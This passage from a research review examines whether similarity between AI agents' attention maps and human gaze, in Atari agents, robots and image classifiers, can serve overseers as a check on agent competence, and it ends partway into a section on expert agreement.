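Guo and colleagues trained 540 agents on six games: Breakout, Freeway, Frostbite, Ms. Pac-Man, Montezuma's Revenge and Seaquest. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a popular method of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from reward by trial and error. The agents received the screen image and the reward, but no human data. For each setting, they trained five agents that differed only in their random seed.

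For the comparison, the researchers let a trained agent play each game to the end and sampled 100 frames. They made the agents' saliency maps with the blurring method and predicted the human maps with a network trained on Atari-HEAD. On human play kept out of training, the predicted maps had an average correlation (CC) of 0.56 with recorded gaze, ranging from 0.45 in Montezuma's Revenge to 0.67 in Ms. Pac-Man.

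Agents trained with different random seeds produced very similar saliency maps, with an average correlation coefficient (CC) of 0.924, so the researchers averaged the five maps. The results therefore don't depend on a single training run.

### Similarity and score

Guo and colleagues saved copies of the agents at ten points in training and compared each copy's map with the human one. The average CC rose from 0.170 before training to 0.320 after. More than half of the final similarity was therefore present before the agents had learned anything, because untrained networks already respond to conspicuous objects, which people also tend to look at.

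The agents' scores rose as their attention became more similar to the human map, with an average correlation of 0.813. When the researchers replaced the human map with a map of whatever was moving on the screen, the correlation fell to 0.404. With a map of low-level saliency, meaning contrasts of brightness, colour and orientation, it was −0.258, so as the agents improved, their attention tended to move away from things that merely stood out.

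These averages cover five games, because the agents never scored a point in Montezuma's Revenge and the correlation there is undefined. The results for the individual games are less tidy:

| Game | Human gaze, during training | Motion, during training | Low-level saliency, during training | Human gaze, across algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.66 | 0.64 | −0.66 | 0.63 |
| Freeway | 0.88 | 0.77 | −0.08 | 0.74 |
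| Frostbite | 0.79 | −0.09 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.91 | 0.82 | −0.59 | 0.93 |
| Seaquest | 0.82 | −0.12 | −0.65 | 0.55 |
| Average | 0.81 | 0.40 | −0.26 | 0.63 |

Each number is the correlation between the game score and the agent's similarity to the kind of map in the column heading. In Breakout, Freeway and Ms. Pac-Man, similarity to the motion map correlates with the score nearly as strongly as similarity to human gaze does. Most of the gap between the averages comes from Frostbite and Seaquest.

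The last column comes from a separate test on finished agents that other researchers had trained with different methods, including DQN, Rainbow and two evolutionary algorithms. This test is closer to what an overseer needs, because it compares different agents rather than one agent at different stages of training. The average correlation was 0.631. In Frostbite it was 0.30, too weak to distinguish from chance with 24 agents. The agents also came in groups that shared an algorithm, so they provide less independent evidence than 24 unrelated agents would.

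### Training time as a common cause

Within a training run, anything that rises steadily will correlate with the score. An agent that has trained for longer plays better and also has a more human-like attention map, but the map may not be why it plays better. Guo and colleagues call small changes in similarity to human attention "reliable predictors" of changes in performance, but the number of training steps might have predicted the score just as well.

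In Montezuma's Revenge, the agents' attention maps became more human-like during training while their score stayed at zero. An overseer who tracked only this similarity would have thought the agents were learning to play.

The correlation between similarity and score also weakened when Guo and colleagues used recorded fixations on frames from human play instead of predicted gaze on frames from the agents' play. When they measured similarity by Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL), the correlation averaged 0.79 across the five games in the original test and 0.68 in this one. In Frostbite it was only 0.34, and it was −0.46 when they instead measured how much of the fixated area the agent attended to. Neither Frostbite figure was statistically significant.

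A better test would compare agents that have trained for equally long but attend to different things. Agents that differ only in their random seed are unsuitable because their attention maps are nearly identical. Researchers could also change an agent's attention directly and see whether its score changes.

The range of skill in the study also limits the conclusion. The PPO agents' best score in Seaquest was about 1,800. *CR-Eyes* (Lorenz, Konzack and colleagues, 2026) lists 64,710 for the human players in Atari-HEAD and 356,584 for Dreamer, a later agent that learns a model of the game. Guo and colleagues therefore observed agents that improved from very poor play but remained far below expert level. Similarity might stop rising, or fall, once agents overtake the people they are compared with. Christian and colleagues cite evidence of a similar decline in image recognition, where networks'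 attention has become less like people's as their accuracy has improved. More recent agents trained without gaze data do not always match human attention either. In *Gaze-Regularized Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), the ten image patches that an ordinary robot controller attended to most overlapped with human gaze by only 19% on average.

### Short-sighted and far-sighted agents

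Guo and colleagues varied the discount factor, γ, as well as training time, using seven values of γ from 0.1 to 0.9999. The discount factor sets how much later rewards count for an agent. A reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its full value, so it loses half its value in about 7 steps when γ is 0.9, 69 steps at the usual setting of 0.99, and about 6,900 steps at 0.9999.

Averaged over the games, attention was most human-like at 0.9. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks, the agent trained at 0.9 attended mainly to the ball. The agent trained at 0.9999 attended to the number of lives left, which people rarely look at and which matters only much later in the game. The agent trained at 0.99 attended to both.

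The same experiment explains why the Seaquest agent attended to the oxygen bar while an enemy approached. Agents with γ at 0.99 or higher attended to the bar, but at 0.9 the agent attended to the enemy, in line with the human attention map, and scored 15% higher than at 0.99. The corresponding gain in Ms. Pac-Man was 18%. These two games are the study's best example of how the check could help a developer, because the difference from human attention pointed to a setting that was lowering the agent's score.

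Choosing the setting that made attention most human-like would not have worked as a general rule. In most of the games, the agents scored best at 0.99, though their attention was often more human-like at lower values. In Frostbite, similarity peaked at 0.7 by CC and at 0.5 by KL.

Attending to a life counter is also not a fault in itself. A person may remember how many lives are left, while an agent reads the number off the screen. Both use the same information, but only the agent's use of it appears on an attention map. An overseer who treated every such difference as a warning would raise many false alarms. The most far-sighted agents did play badly, but their maps alone could not have shown whether attention to the counter was the reason.

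### Bad perception and bad policy

An agent can fail because it overlooks something important, or because it attends to the right thing and then acts badly. Guo and colleagues call the first "bad perception" and the second "bad policy". The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. An agent that overlooks enemies may need help seeing them, while one that attends to an enemy and still runs into it needs to learn how to respond.

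To tell bad perception from bad policy, the researchers collected 100 frames per game from just before an agent lost a life. They left out Freeway, which the agents played almost perfectly. They diagnosed bad perception if an agent's attention was less human-like in these frames than in ordinary ones, and bad policy if it was more human-like.

In Montezuma's Revenge, similarity fell before a lost life. In one frame, the agent attended to the bottom of a ladder, while the human map highlighted the player's character and a nearby enemy. Similarity also fell in Frostbite, where an agent attended to the entrance of an igloo as an enemy came in from the left. In Ms. Pac-Man, similarity rose before a lost life. The agent attended to Pac-Man and the approaching ghost, much as a person would, but ran into the ghost. Similarity also rose in Seaquest. In one frame, both maps highlighted an empty oxygen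 bar, but the agent had failed to surface in time. Both kinds of failure occurred in Breakout, where the agent sometimes overlooked the ball and sometimes attended to it but missed a shot it could still have made.

An alarm that goes off when similarity drops would have worked in Montezuma's Revenge, but in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest it would have gone off less often than usual before the agent died. Krauss and Yairi (2025) overlook this difference in *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning*. They write that Guo and colleagues found agents failing more often when their attention diverges from human gaze, although the result was the opposite in Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest.

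The diagnosis is also hard to test. A fall in similarity counts as evidence of bad perception and a rise counts as evidence of bad policy, so neither result could show that the method is wrong. The method would be more convincing if it predicted which remedy works. For example, making the enemy easier to see should help an agent with bad perception much more than one with bad policy.

The rise in Ms. Pac-Man could have other causes. Just before the agent loses a life, the ghost is next to Pac-Man, so nearly everything that matters is in one small area, and any two reasonable maps would tend to agree there. A fair comparison would use equally dangerous frames that the agent survived, but Guo and colleagues compared the fatal frames with a sample from the whole game.

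The last frame before a death may also come too late to show the mistake. By the time the oxygen bar in Seaquest is empty, the submarine should already have surfaced. The agent may have neglected the bar while there was still time to surface and attended to it only at the end. Its attention would then look human-like in the frame the researchers examined, and they would classify a failure of perception as a failure of policy.

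The human maps are also less certain in these frames, because the gaze-prediction network learned from skilled players, who seldom get into such trouble. Its reported accuracy comes from ordinary human play and may not hold in the situations where an overseer would most want to rely on it.

### Objects the agent has not seen before

The check may be more useful for finding gaps in what an agent has learned. Guo and colleagues took late-game frames from the human recordings, at scores higher than the agents had reached, and compared the maps again. The gaze predictions are more reliable here because the frames come from human play.

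Similarity fell significantly in Frostbite and Montezuma's Revenge, where the later stages contain new objects. In a Frostbite frame, humans attended to the area around a polar bear that the agent had never encountered. In Montezuma's Revenge, humans attended to a new fire hazard, while the agent attended to a familiar skull. Similarity rose in the late stages of Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, which have no new objects, only faster and more numerous ones. Guo and colleagues suspect that danger again made the maps more similar, but say that testing this needs a controlled experiment.

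In Breakout, CC fell significantly. KL hardly changed because the agent still attended to the ball and paddle, but the unfamiliar arrangement of bricks may have altered the rest of its attention map. The drop in CC would have led an overseer to investigate a problem they would have missed using KL alone.

These results suggest a modest use for the check. A drop in similarity can point a person to frames where the agent may be ignoring something new, and the person can then find out whether it matters. Guo and colleagues recommend this kind of use, treating a saliency map as a source of hypotheses that people can test by changing the game and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes.

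### How well gaze matches what players use

The check treats gaze as a guide to what matters for a decision. Krauss and Yairi looked for what matters in a different way, by dividing each frame into a 21-by-21 grid and training a network to select the few cells that were enough to predict the player's next action. They did this for human play from Atari-HEAD and again for play by agents that outscore people on average. They then measured how much predicted human gaze fell on the selected cells, on a scale where cells chosen at random score 1.

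Across six games, the cells selected from human play scored 3.75 for how well they matched human gaze, those selected from agent play scored 3.25, and a plain blob in the centre of the screen scored 2.92. With only six games, the human cells' lead over the agents' cells and the blob was not statistically significant in either case. In Space Invaders, the agents' cells scored higher than the human ones, 3.98 to 3.34. In Enduro, a racing game, the blob scored 5.05 and the human cells only 3.36.

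If the cells that predict people's own actions match people's gaze only slightly better than an agent's cells do, a somewhat lower score is only weak evidence that the agent is using the wrong information. The cells that predict people's actions are also an imperfect record of what players used, since a cell can help predict an action without the player having attended to it.

Krauss and Yairi also trained new agents by reinforcement learning while hiding most of the screen's features from them. They scaled the scores so that random play was 0 and an agent that saw everything was 1. Agents that saw only the 16% of features most useful for predicting human actions scored 1.10, which was not significantly better than seeing everything. Agents scored 0.68 when the researchers suppressed the features useful for predicting human actions and kept the rest. Agents that saw only the 16% of features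 where people were most likely to look scored even lower, at 0.52.

The cut-off was severe, and Krauss and Yairi say a gentler use of gaze might do better. Still, the result suggests that to play well, an agent may have to attend to more than a human gaze map shows.

### An agent with an eye to move

In most studies, researchers have to compare a person's eye movements with an estimate of what a network responds to. Lorenz and colleagues avoided the need for an estimate by building an agent, CR-Eyes, that has to look around. It sees one of 25 patches of the screen at a time and remembers the last four it saw. At every step, it chooses both a move in the game and the next place to look. It can pause the game, as the players in Atari-HEAD could, but pausing and large eye movements reduce its reward. The researchers adjusted these penalties to match human data.

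Lorenz and colleagues tested CR-Eyes on Asterix, H.E.R.O. and Seaquest. Over a whole Seaquest episode, the agent looked mostly around the starting point in the upper left, while people looked mostly at the centre. Much of this difference came from the agent dying early. When the researchers cut the human recordings to the length of the agent's games, the two gaze maps looked much more alike.

The order and timing of the eye movements still did not match. In one Asterix scene, the player's character was in the top left corner while the agent looked at an empty area on the right. The agent regularly missed approaching enemies. People mostly paused when a scene was complicated, whereas the agent mostly paused shortly before losing. Even with pausing, the agent scored 68 in Seaquest, less than half of what a non-expert scores without pausing.

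A map that adds up gaze over many frames can look human even if the agent often looks at the wrong place at the wrong time. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that saliency maps alone don't sufficiently measure how an agent samples a scene. Guo and colleagues reduce this problem by comparing frame by frame, but their comparison also leaves out the order in which a player looks at things.

### Separating the task from the picture

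A high similarity score can also reflect features of the image that attract any viewer. One way to remove their influence is to keep the image the same and change the task. Zhang (2026), in *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*, did this with two models that had no gaze training, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4. One group of people had searched each of 4,887 photographs for a named object, and another had viewed the photographs freely to remember them. Zhang gave the models similar instructions and asked them to point to the places they would examine.

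When told to search for an object that was in the picture, Qwen chose points that had a correlation of 0.73 with the fixations of people who were searching and 0.15 with those of people viewing freely. When the object was absent, the correlations were still 0.45 and 0.19, so the match with searchers reflected not only the model's ability to find the object but also, to some extent, where people would expect it to be. Under the free-viewing instruction, its points matched free viewers better than searchers. The attention weights inside both models showed a weaker version of the same pattern.

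Bright objects and a preference for the centre are present under both instructions, so they cannot easily explain why the better match changes with the task. The models again did poorly on the order of looking. In the search task, their sequences of points matched human scanpaths hardly better than the same points in shuffled order.

Comparing tasks can also change which network seems most human. In the captioning study by Christian and colleagues, the two networks most similar to human gaze changed their maps too little when the task changed. Their maps for the two tasks correlated at about 0.75, compared with 0.66 for people. The other two networks changed their maps much more than people did, with correlations of about 0.35. None of the four matched people both in where they attended and in how much the task affected it.

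Even similar mistakes can come from the task rather than from a similar way of searching. In *Human-Like Attention?* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2026), 1,250 people and three Google models searched for a yellow square or cube among up to 256 other items. Across 18 kinds of display, the error rates of people and models correlated at 0.82, because the same displays were hard for both. But people took extra time before deciding that the target was absent, whereas the models often defaulted to one answer. When the target differed from the other items only in its surface texture, the models missed it about half the time in the largest displays and almost never reported a target that wasn't there.

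### Agents that drive or use screens

Using attention as a check is well known in driving. According to the survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), attention-based networks help verify whether a driving model's failures resemble plausible limits of human perception. Recent systems also train on records of human attention. For *FocusDrive*, Liu, Ke and colleagues (2026) had a person mark the most important object in selected driving scenes, then trained a model to name that object and point to its place in the image before planning a route.

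A planner that declares its focus in this way gives an overseer something definite to compare with a driver's gaze. But Liu and colleagues tested gaze prediction and driving on separate datasets, so their results do not show whether a mismatch with human gaze predicts a bad plan.

The closest gaze comparison for agents that operate computers is *UIGaze*, in which Song, Lee and Seo (2026) asked nine models to predict 30 to 50 points where people would look on each of 1,980 screenshots. They compared the predictions with the recorded gaze of 62 people, who looked at each image for seven seconds. GPT-5.4 came closest, with a correlation coefficient (CC) of 0.408. UI-TARS 1.5, the only model built specifically to operate interfaces, came last at 0.086, and its predictions for mobile screens had no correlation with human gaze.

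Song and colleagues measured how well the models predicted human gaze, not what the models themselves responded to, so this result doesn't show that a capable screen agent can attend quite differently from people. UI-TARS may just be bad at an unfamiliar prediction task. The people were also looking at pictures of interfaces rather than using them, and someone who wants to change a setting looks at different things from someone who is just looking. *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments* (2026) also measured predictions rather than the model's own attention, and found that GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.515 with human gaze.

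An overseer can also compare a screen agent's actions with a person's, without estimating attention. *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction* (2026) found that agents usually achieved the same main goal as people and used similar methods, although their clicks and keystrokes differed. The agents made fewer corrections and often left out secondary goals, such as seeking help or closing extra windows. Records of actions show these omissions directly. Comparing attention could miss them, because an agent could attend to the same parts of the screen as a person and still leave the windows open.

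## The case that machines need not look where people look

Researchers who train an agent on expert gaze, or check it against expert gaze, treat eye movements as a guide to what a task requires. But eye movements also depend on the limits of the human eye, and sceptics argue that a machine without those limits need not reproduce the movements.

Hassler, Henrich and colleagues (2026) explain in *FoAViS* that only the centre of the visual field is sharp, so people have the difficult task of identifying what they are looking at while using coarse information from the periphery to decide where to look next. A driver can't see the mirror and the road sharply at the same time, so they glance at the mirror and then rely on memory. A network that receives the whole camera image can process both at once. If it has no memory, it has to process the mirror in every frame, including those in which the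 driver is looking at the road.

Some fixations are also exploratory. Christian and colleagues point out that people look around a new photograph to find what is worth describing, whereas their captioning networks process all 196 patches at once. A gaze map therefore includes places that a person looked at and dismissed, and a network trained to match it learns to attend to those places too.

Hassler and colleagues tested a network with the same limits. It samples an image densely around one point and sparsely everywhere else, stores what it has seen in a spatial memory and chooses where to look next. They trained it to classify images or to label every pixel, without human gaze data. It learned to look at informative regions, chose different places for different tasks and, like people, tended not to return to places it had just looked at. Hassler and colleagues also describe a 2017 experiment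 by Cheung and colleagues, whose network could learn how to arrange its sampling points. That network developed a sharp centre and a coarse periphery only when it could shift its gaze but could not zoom. These results suggest that much of what makes gaze look human comes from having a narrow view.

Another argument is that matching experts' attention can hold back an agent meant to outperform them, because the agent will overlook any useful cue that they overlook. Even the Atari agents that Guo and colleagues trained often scored best at settings where their attention was not the most human-like.

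### Accuracy and human likeness in object recognition

The sceptics' largest body of evidence comes from networks that name the object in a photograph. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) compared 84 of them with people on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The human data came mostly from ClickMe, a game in which players uncover the parts of a photograph that they think will let a partner recognise the object. The importance maps record deliberate clicks, not eye movements, so the fovea can't explain a mismatch. A mismatch suggests that the network relies on different parts of the object or on its surroundings.

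Fel and colleagues correlated these ClickMe maps with each network's gradient map and divided the result by the agreement between two halves of the players. The most human-like network, DenseNet121, reached only 38% of the human level. Likeness fell among more accurate networks. ConvNeXt was the most accurate, at 85.8%, but its likeness was 22%, the same as BagNet33's, which was only 63% accurate. Only half of the 84 networks matched the human maps better than a single average ClickMe map did.

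The researchers also tested how people and networks use the important parts. They hid some of those parts and gave people 550 milliseconds to decide whether the photograph showed an animal. People's accuracy rose in a characteristic way as more of the object became visible, and the networks that were best at ImageNet again tended to be less like people.

Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025), in *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, found the same reversal in a larger and newer set of networks, about 30% of which were as accurate as people. A ResNet50 trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to images matched the importance maps best, and the match fell steeply among more accurate networks. Linsley and colleagues also used the networks to predict the responses of neurons in monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects.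 The predictions improved as accuracy on ImageNet rose to about 70%, then got worse as it rose further. EVA-02, a 2023 network that outperformed people on ImageNet, predicted the neurons no better than a small network from 2019.

Research from 2026 complicates the claim of a decline. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) compared more than 600 networks with eight sets of brain recordings from macaques and people, and found that more pretraining improves the match, but that the gains level off. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) warns that larger networks may get better at predicting neural responses while computing in a less brain-like way. Christian and colleagues found that two large vision-language models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, matched people's gaze about as well as the researchers' own best network, which has about 63 million.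 Whether likeness falls or just stops rising depends on what researchers measure, but none of these studies suggests that it will keep growing as networks improve.

How closely a network's attention resembles human gaze also depends on the network's design. Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, compared three types of image classifier with recorded gaze on birds, chest X-rays and faces. One type, Mamba, did well on X-rays, but on natural images its saliency maps could cover almost the same area as human gaze yet have almost no correlation with it. The researchers used a different saliency method for each type of network, so some of the differences may come from the methods.

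### New cues or shortcuts

Accurate networks may differ from people because they have found real cues that people cannot use. Linsley and colleagues think such cues could be valuable in biomedical imaging. Fel and colleagues note that biology can supply a definite right answer in that field, and that some networks have outperformed people there. An agent made to look where a doctor looks might never find these cues.

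The networks may also have learned shortcuts. Linsley and colleagues report that accurate networks rely on background textures, watermarks and labels printed in the picture. Fel and colleagues consider it equally likely that some of the improvement on ImageNet comes from such shortcuts. A network that recognises an object by a photographer's watermark gets a higher score and a less human map, but fails when the watermark is missing.

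Researchers can't distinguish between these explanations using ImageNet accuracy, because both kinds of cue raise it. They would have to remove the suspected cue or test the network on images where the cue no longer appears with the object. Until they do, the drift shows that a network can score very well without human-like attention, but not that it will perform equally well under a distribution shift.

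### Robots that learn where to look

Sceptics can accept that an agent benefits from concentrating on part of a scene, but they claim it can learn which part from the task, without anyone recording an expert's eyes. Kerr, Hari and colleagues (2025), in *Eye, Robot*, tried this with a robot arm and a camera that swivels like an eyeball. People first operated the arm by remote control while a 360-degree camera filmed the scene. The researchers could then use the film to reconstruct what the swivelling camera would have seen in any direction at any moment.

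They then trained two controllers together. The hand learns by behaviour cloning, using only what the eye sees. The eye learns by reinforcement learning and earns more reward the closer the hand's predicted path is to the one the human operator chose. The eye therefore learns to look wherever the view helps the hand predict the right movement. To speed up training, the researchers first taught the eye to find objects, but it could learn to search for a towel without this stage.

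The robot's eye learned to search for objects out of view, to follow moving ones and to switch from the towel to the bucket once the hand had grasped the towel. When placing an eraser on a shelf, the robot succeeded in 60% of ordinary trials, compared with 100% for a robot with a camera on its wrist. When someone moved the shelf during the task, the robot with the eye succeeded every time and the one with the wrist camera 10% of the time, because the wrist camera could not look for the shelf.

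This eye has a built-in fovea. When Kerr and colleagues replaced it with uniform resolution, keeping the amount of image data the same, the eye kept the target only loosely in view instead of centring it. The average error in reaching for an emergency stop button rose from 4.4 to 6.4 centimetres, and a yellow cup could draw the eye's attention away from the button. The result supports the view that a fovea makes precise fixation worthwhile. It also shows that a fovea can help a machine with limited computing power, so human-like looking isn't always a handicap.

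Learning from the task does not prevent shortcuts either. The robot sometimes looked left, saw no towel and reached for an average position on the right without looking there. This worked often enough in the recordings, which contained few towels near the edges of the workspace.

### EyeRobot 2.0

In *EyeRobot 2.0*, Hari, Kerr and colleagues (2026) extended the method to precise work with two arms, such as putting a straw through the lid of a cup. The physical camera has two lenses and stays fixed. Software turns both views towards a single point in the scene and processes the area around it in more detail.

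Training has two stages. In the first, a gaze controller learns to fixate any object it is told to find, and earns more reward the closer its fixation point is to the object's centre. In the second, a selector learns which object to look at and when. Its reward depends on how accurately the arm controller, which is learning at the same time, predicts the human operator's movements. No one supplies gaze data, but people list the objects that matter in each task, so the system still relies on some human knowledge of what is relevant.

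Across seven real tasks, EyeRobot 2.0 succeeded in about 67% of trials, compared with 27% for a robot with the same camera but no gaze and 52% for one with a head camera and two wrist cameras. Its advantage over the robot with wrist cameras was greatest when the object in the gripper blocked those cameras' view. In that case, EyeRobot 2.0 succeeded in 48% of trials and the other robot in 22%.

Better views explain only part of this gain. EyeRobot 2.0 also describes its arm movements relative to where it is looking, so the same grasp has a similar description wherever the object lies. When Hari and colleagues removed this feature in simulation, success fell by 21 percentage points, to about the level of a robot without gaze. Removing the fovea made no difference in simulation but lowered success by 20 points on the real robot.

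The researchers also scattered colourful distractor objects on the table in three of the tasks. The figures are rates of success on the whole task, except in the last column:

| Task | EyeRobot 2.0, no distractors | EyeRobot 2.0, distractors | Wrist cameras, distractors | EyeRobot 2.0, distractors, first grasp only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrench | 76% | 20% | 16% | 80% |
| Tea | 80% | 16% | 16% | 52% |
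| Tape | 94% | 32% | 0% | 92% |

In clutter, learning where to look from the task helped the robot pick up the right object first. Over the three tasks, it made 56 of 75 first grasps, compared with 35 for the robot with wrist cameras. But it rarely finished the task, and it succeeded far less often than on a clear table.

The robot also looked at a pencil pouch during parts of a task that involved capping a marker, which an observer might not expect. The pouch had always been roughly straight ahead in the recordings, and Hari and colleagues think the robot used it as a fixed reference point. Someone comparing the robot's gaze with a human's might call this a mistake, but it could help the robot as long as the pouch stays where it is.

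### Training attention on a robot's own errors

*ActGaze* needs neither a moving eye nor a list of objects. It starts with a vision-language-action policy, a robot controller that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ActGaze*, first train the policy on demonstrations until it predicts the operator's actions well. They then freeze it, hide part of its input and measure how much worse its predictions become:

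r(S) = L(I with S hidden) − L(I)

Here I is the set of camera images, S is the hidden region and L is the error in predicting the demonstrated action. The researchers mask a whole camera view to find out how much that camera matters, and blur small blocks of patches to find out which parts of the view matter. A small additional network, the gaze head, learns to predict the resulting relevance map from the unaltered images. Finally, they train the policy again, minimising

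L + λ · ‖α − ĝ‖²

where α is the policy's attention weights, ĝ is the gaze head's map and λ sets how strongly the two have to agree.

On four tasks that require very precise alignment, such as plugging in a 24-pin connector, this raised the success rate from 77.0% to 91.5%, over 200 trials for each policy. The share of the policy's attention on regions that human annotators had marked as relevant rose from 16.3% to 35.7%, although training never used those marks. The robot's attention therefore became more like human judgement as a by-product of learning from its own errors. This supports the idea that people and capable machines attend to the same things, but it weakens the case for collecting gaze data to produce that match.

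Zhu and colleagues also compared ActGaze with two methods that rely on another AI model to draw boxes around the relevant objects. On two of the tasks, ActGaze succeeded in 87.5% of trials and the other methods in 55.0% and 62.5%. The researchers suggest that a box around a whole object is too coarse when only the edge of an opening matters. They did not compare ActGaze with training on human gaze, so the result does not show which is better.

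A short proof motivates the relevance score. Let Ŷ be the best possible prediction of the action from everything the robot sees, and Ŷ₋S the best prediction without region S. For squared error, the cost of losing the region is

V(S) = E‖Ŷ − Ŷ₋S‖²

The best predictor's errors are uncorrelated with anything that can be calculated from its inputs, so expanding the difference in squared error leaves only this term. A region has no value if removing it never changes the best prediction. ActGaze only approximates V(S), because it gives a blurred image to a policy that was never trained on one, and some of the extra error may come from the unfamiliar blur.

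V(S) measures how well a region predicts the expert's action, not whether the region caused it, so even a perfect measurement of V(S) would not solve causal confusion. Hiding the dashboard light would make predictions much worse for the clone that brakes whenever the light is on, so ActGaze would rate the light as highly relevant and train the clone to attend to it more. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the method inherits the first policy's biases and that repeating the process may not remove them. Their robustness test was also discouraging. In a LEGO assembly task with 20 trials per condition, ActGaze succeeded 15 times amid clutter, against 13 for the original policy, and both succeeded 11 times under strong lighting.

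### Networks that are both accurate and human-like

Fel and colleagues showed that accuracy and human likeness are compatible, which weakens the sceptics' evidence from object recognition. Their training method, the neural harmonizer, penalizes differences between a network's gradient map and the ClickMe map of the same photograph. It compares the maps at several levels of detail and concentrates on the most important regions. In a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a set of patches, the method raised human likeness from 28.7% to 72.6% of the human level and accuracy by 4%. The network also became more like people in how it used partly hidden objects, although the method had not trained it to do so.

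This shows that networks can become more accurate without drifting away from human attention. It does not show how much the human maps contributed to the improvement, because Fel and colleagues compared their networks with ones trained only to classify. A map of the object's outline, for example, might also have discouraged the network from using the background. In one network, EfficientNetB0, likeness to human attention rose sharply but accuracy hardly changed. Accuracy was also measured on ImageNet, so the higher scores are not yet evidence of better generalization.

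A network's maps can also become more like people's without training on human maps. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) varied only what a network was trained to do, from purely naming objects (α = 0) to purely modeling what images look like (α = 1), with a mix of the two in between. The network's maps matched ClickMe maps best at α = 0.3, where they concentrated on the object. They were scattered at 0 and lost focus again well above 0.3.

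Mixed training also produced the most human-like results on five other tests, but the best mixture varied. It was about 0.5 for judging how glossy a surface looks and 0.8 for reproducing people's uncertainty about ambiguous pictures. Because no single mixture was best on every test, a good match to importance maps is an unreliable sign of human likeness in general. The study supports the idea that the drift comes partly from training networks only to name objects. It does not show that the more human-like networks are more capable or safer, and Chang Ortega and colleagues warn that such networks can also share people's errors and biases.

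The network with the most human-like importance maps in the study by Linsley and colleagues had been trained to resist misleading changes to images. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) tested whether such training makes networks see as people do. They used 1,008 images, each designed to make two robust classifiers give different, confident answers, and asked sixty people to choose between the two answers. Each choice agreed with only one of the two classifiers, so the four classifiers used to make the images had to average about 50% agreement, but none did noticeably better than the rest. The fairer test used 17 robust classifiers that had played no part in making the images. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

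## Do gaze records and saliency maps show what was used?

Comparing a gaze map with a saliency map is useful only if the gaze map shows what the expert used and the saliency map shows what the network used. Either map can leave out something that affected the decision or highlight something that did not.

### Using things without looking at them

Experts often use things they don't look at directly. *Effects of an Active Visuomotor Steering Task on Covert Attention* explains why people who are steering can't avoid this. They see poorly during a saccade, and afterwards the brain needs time to process the new view and plan the next movement, which limits how often the eyes can move. Drivers with too many things to look at in turn have to follow some of them covertly.

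People seem to rely more on peripheral vision as they become more skilled. According to the review *Using Blur for Perceptual Investigation and Training in Sport?*, novices in fast sports tend to process what is in central vision and miss much of the rest, whereas experts take in relevant information from the centre and the periphery at once. *It Takes Two* found a similar difference in chess: when players had to identify a piece, novices looked directly at it more often, while experts looked beside the pieces and at the centre of the board. The two groups moved their eyes in much the same way in a control task unrelated to chess, so the difference probably came from knowing the game. An expert's gaze map could therefore be brightest on an empty part of the board. A method such as GABRIL, which penalises activation where the expert did not look, might then teach an agent to neglect the pieces.

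*The cognitive and perceptual processes that affect observer performance*, a review of research on lung cancer detection, estimates that radiologists reading chest X-rays can use what lies within about 5 degrees of the point they are looking at, and that anything further out contributes little to finding a lesion. The blobs in a gaze map are usually much narrower, so they leave out much of this usable area. But the estimate also limits how much covert attention can explain, since a radiologist still has to look fairly close to a lesion to find it.

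An ordinary eye tracker cannot show whether someone is attending to a place they are not looking at, as *Microsaccades and covert attention* points out. Researchers are studying other signals that might, including microsaccades, tiny eye movements that occur two or three times a second during a fixation. *Imaging the spatiotemporal dynamics of covert attention with a pupillometric probing paradigm* (2026) used pupil responses to track people's attention as it moved from the point they were looking at to one of eight places around it. None of the agents described so far learned from such data.

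Gaze still reflects people's broad priorities. In *Unequal allocation of overt and covert attention in Multiple Object Tracking*, participants followed moving discs and knew that some regions of the screen mattered more than others. They looked longer at the important regions and tracked the discs there more accurately, but did not entirely neglect the rest.

### Looking at things without using them

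People can also look at something and not take it in. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search CT scans for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla in the last scan. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* recounts that only four of the radiologists noticed it, and none of the novices did. Eye tracking showed that 12 of the 20 radiologists who missed the gorilla had looked directly at it. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, a failure to notice something visible because attention is on something else. On a gaze map, their fixations on the gorilla would look just like fixations on a nodule.

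The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found five papers on the effect in radiology. Unlike the gorilla, the unexpected object in some of them was medically important, such as a large breast mass. Expertise usually makes people less prone to inattentional blindness, but *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* found that it can also make them more prone to it.

Even when experts take in what they look at, a long look can mean more than one thing. Researchers on lung cancer detection generally assume that the longer a radiologist looks at a spot, the less confident they are about it, so a bright area on a gaze map may indicate doubt. The review of lung cancer detection also describes a comparison between people and a computer that scanned chest X-rays at random. For the first ten seconds, both covered about the same amount of the image and found nodules about equally well. After that, people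 covered more of the image, but this did not significantly change how many nodules they found.

### How much experts agree

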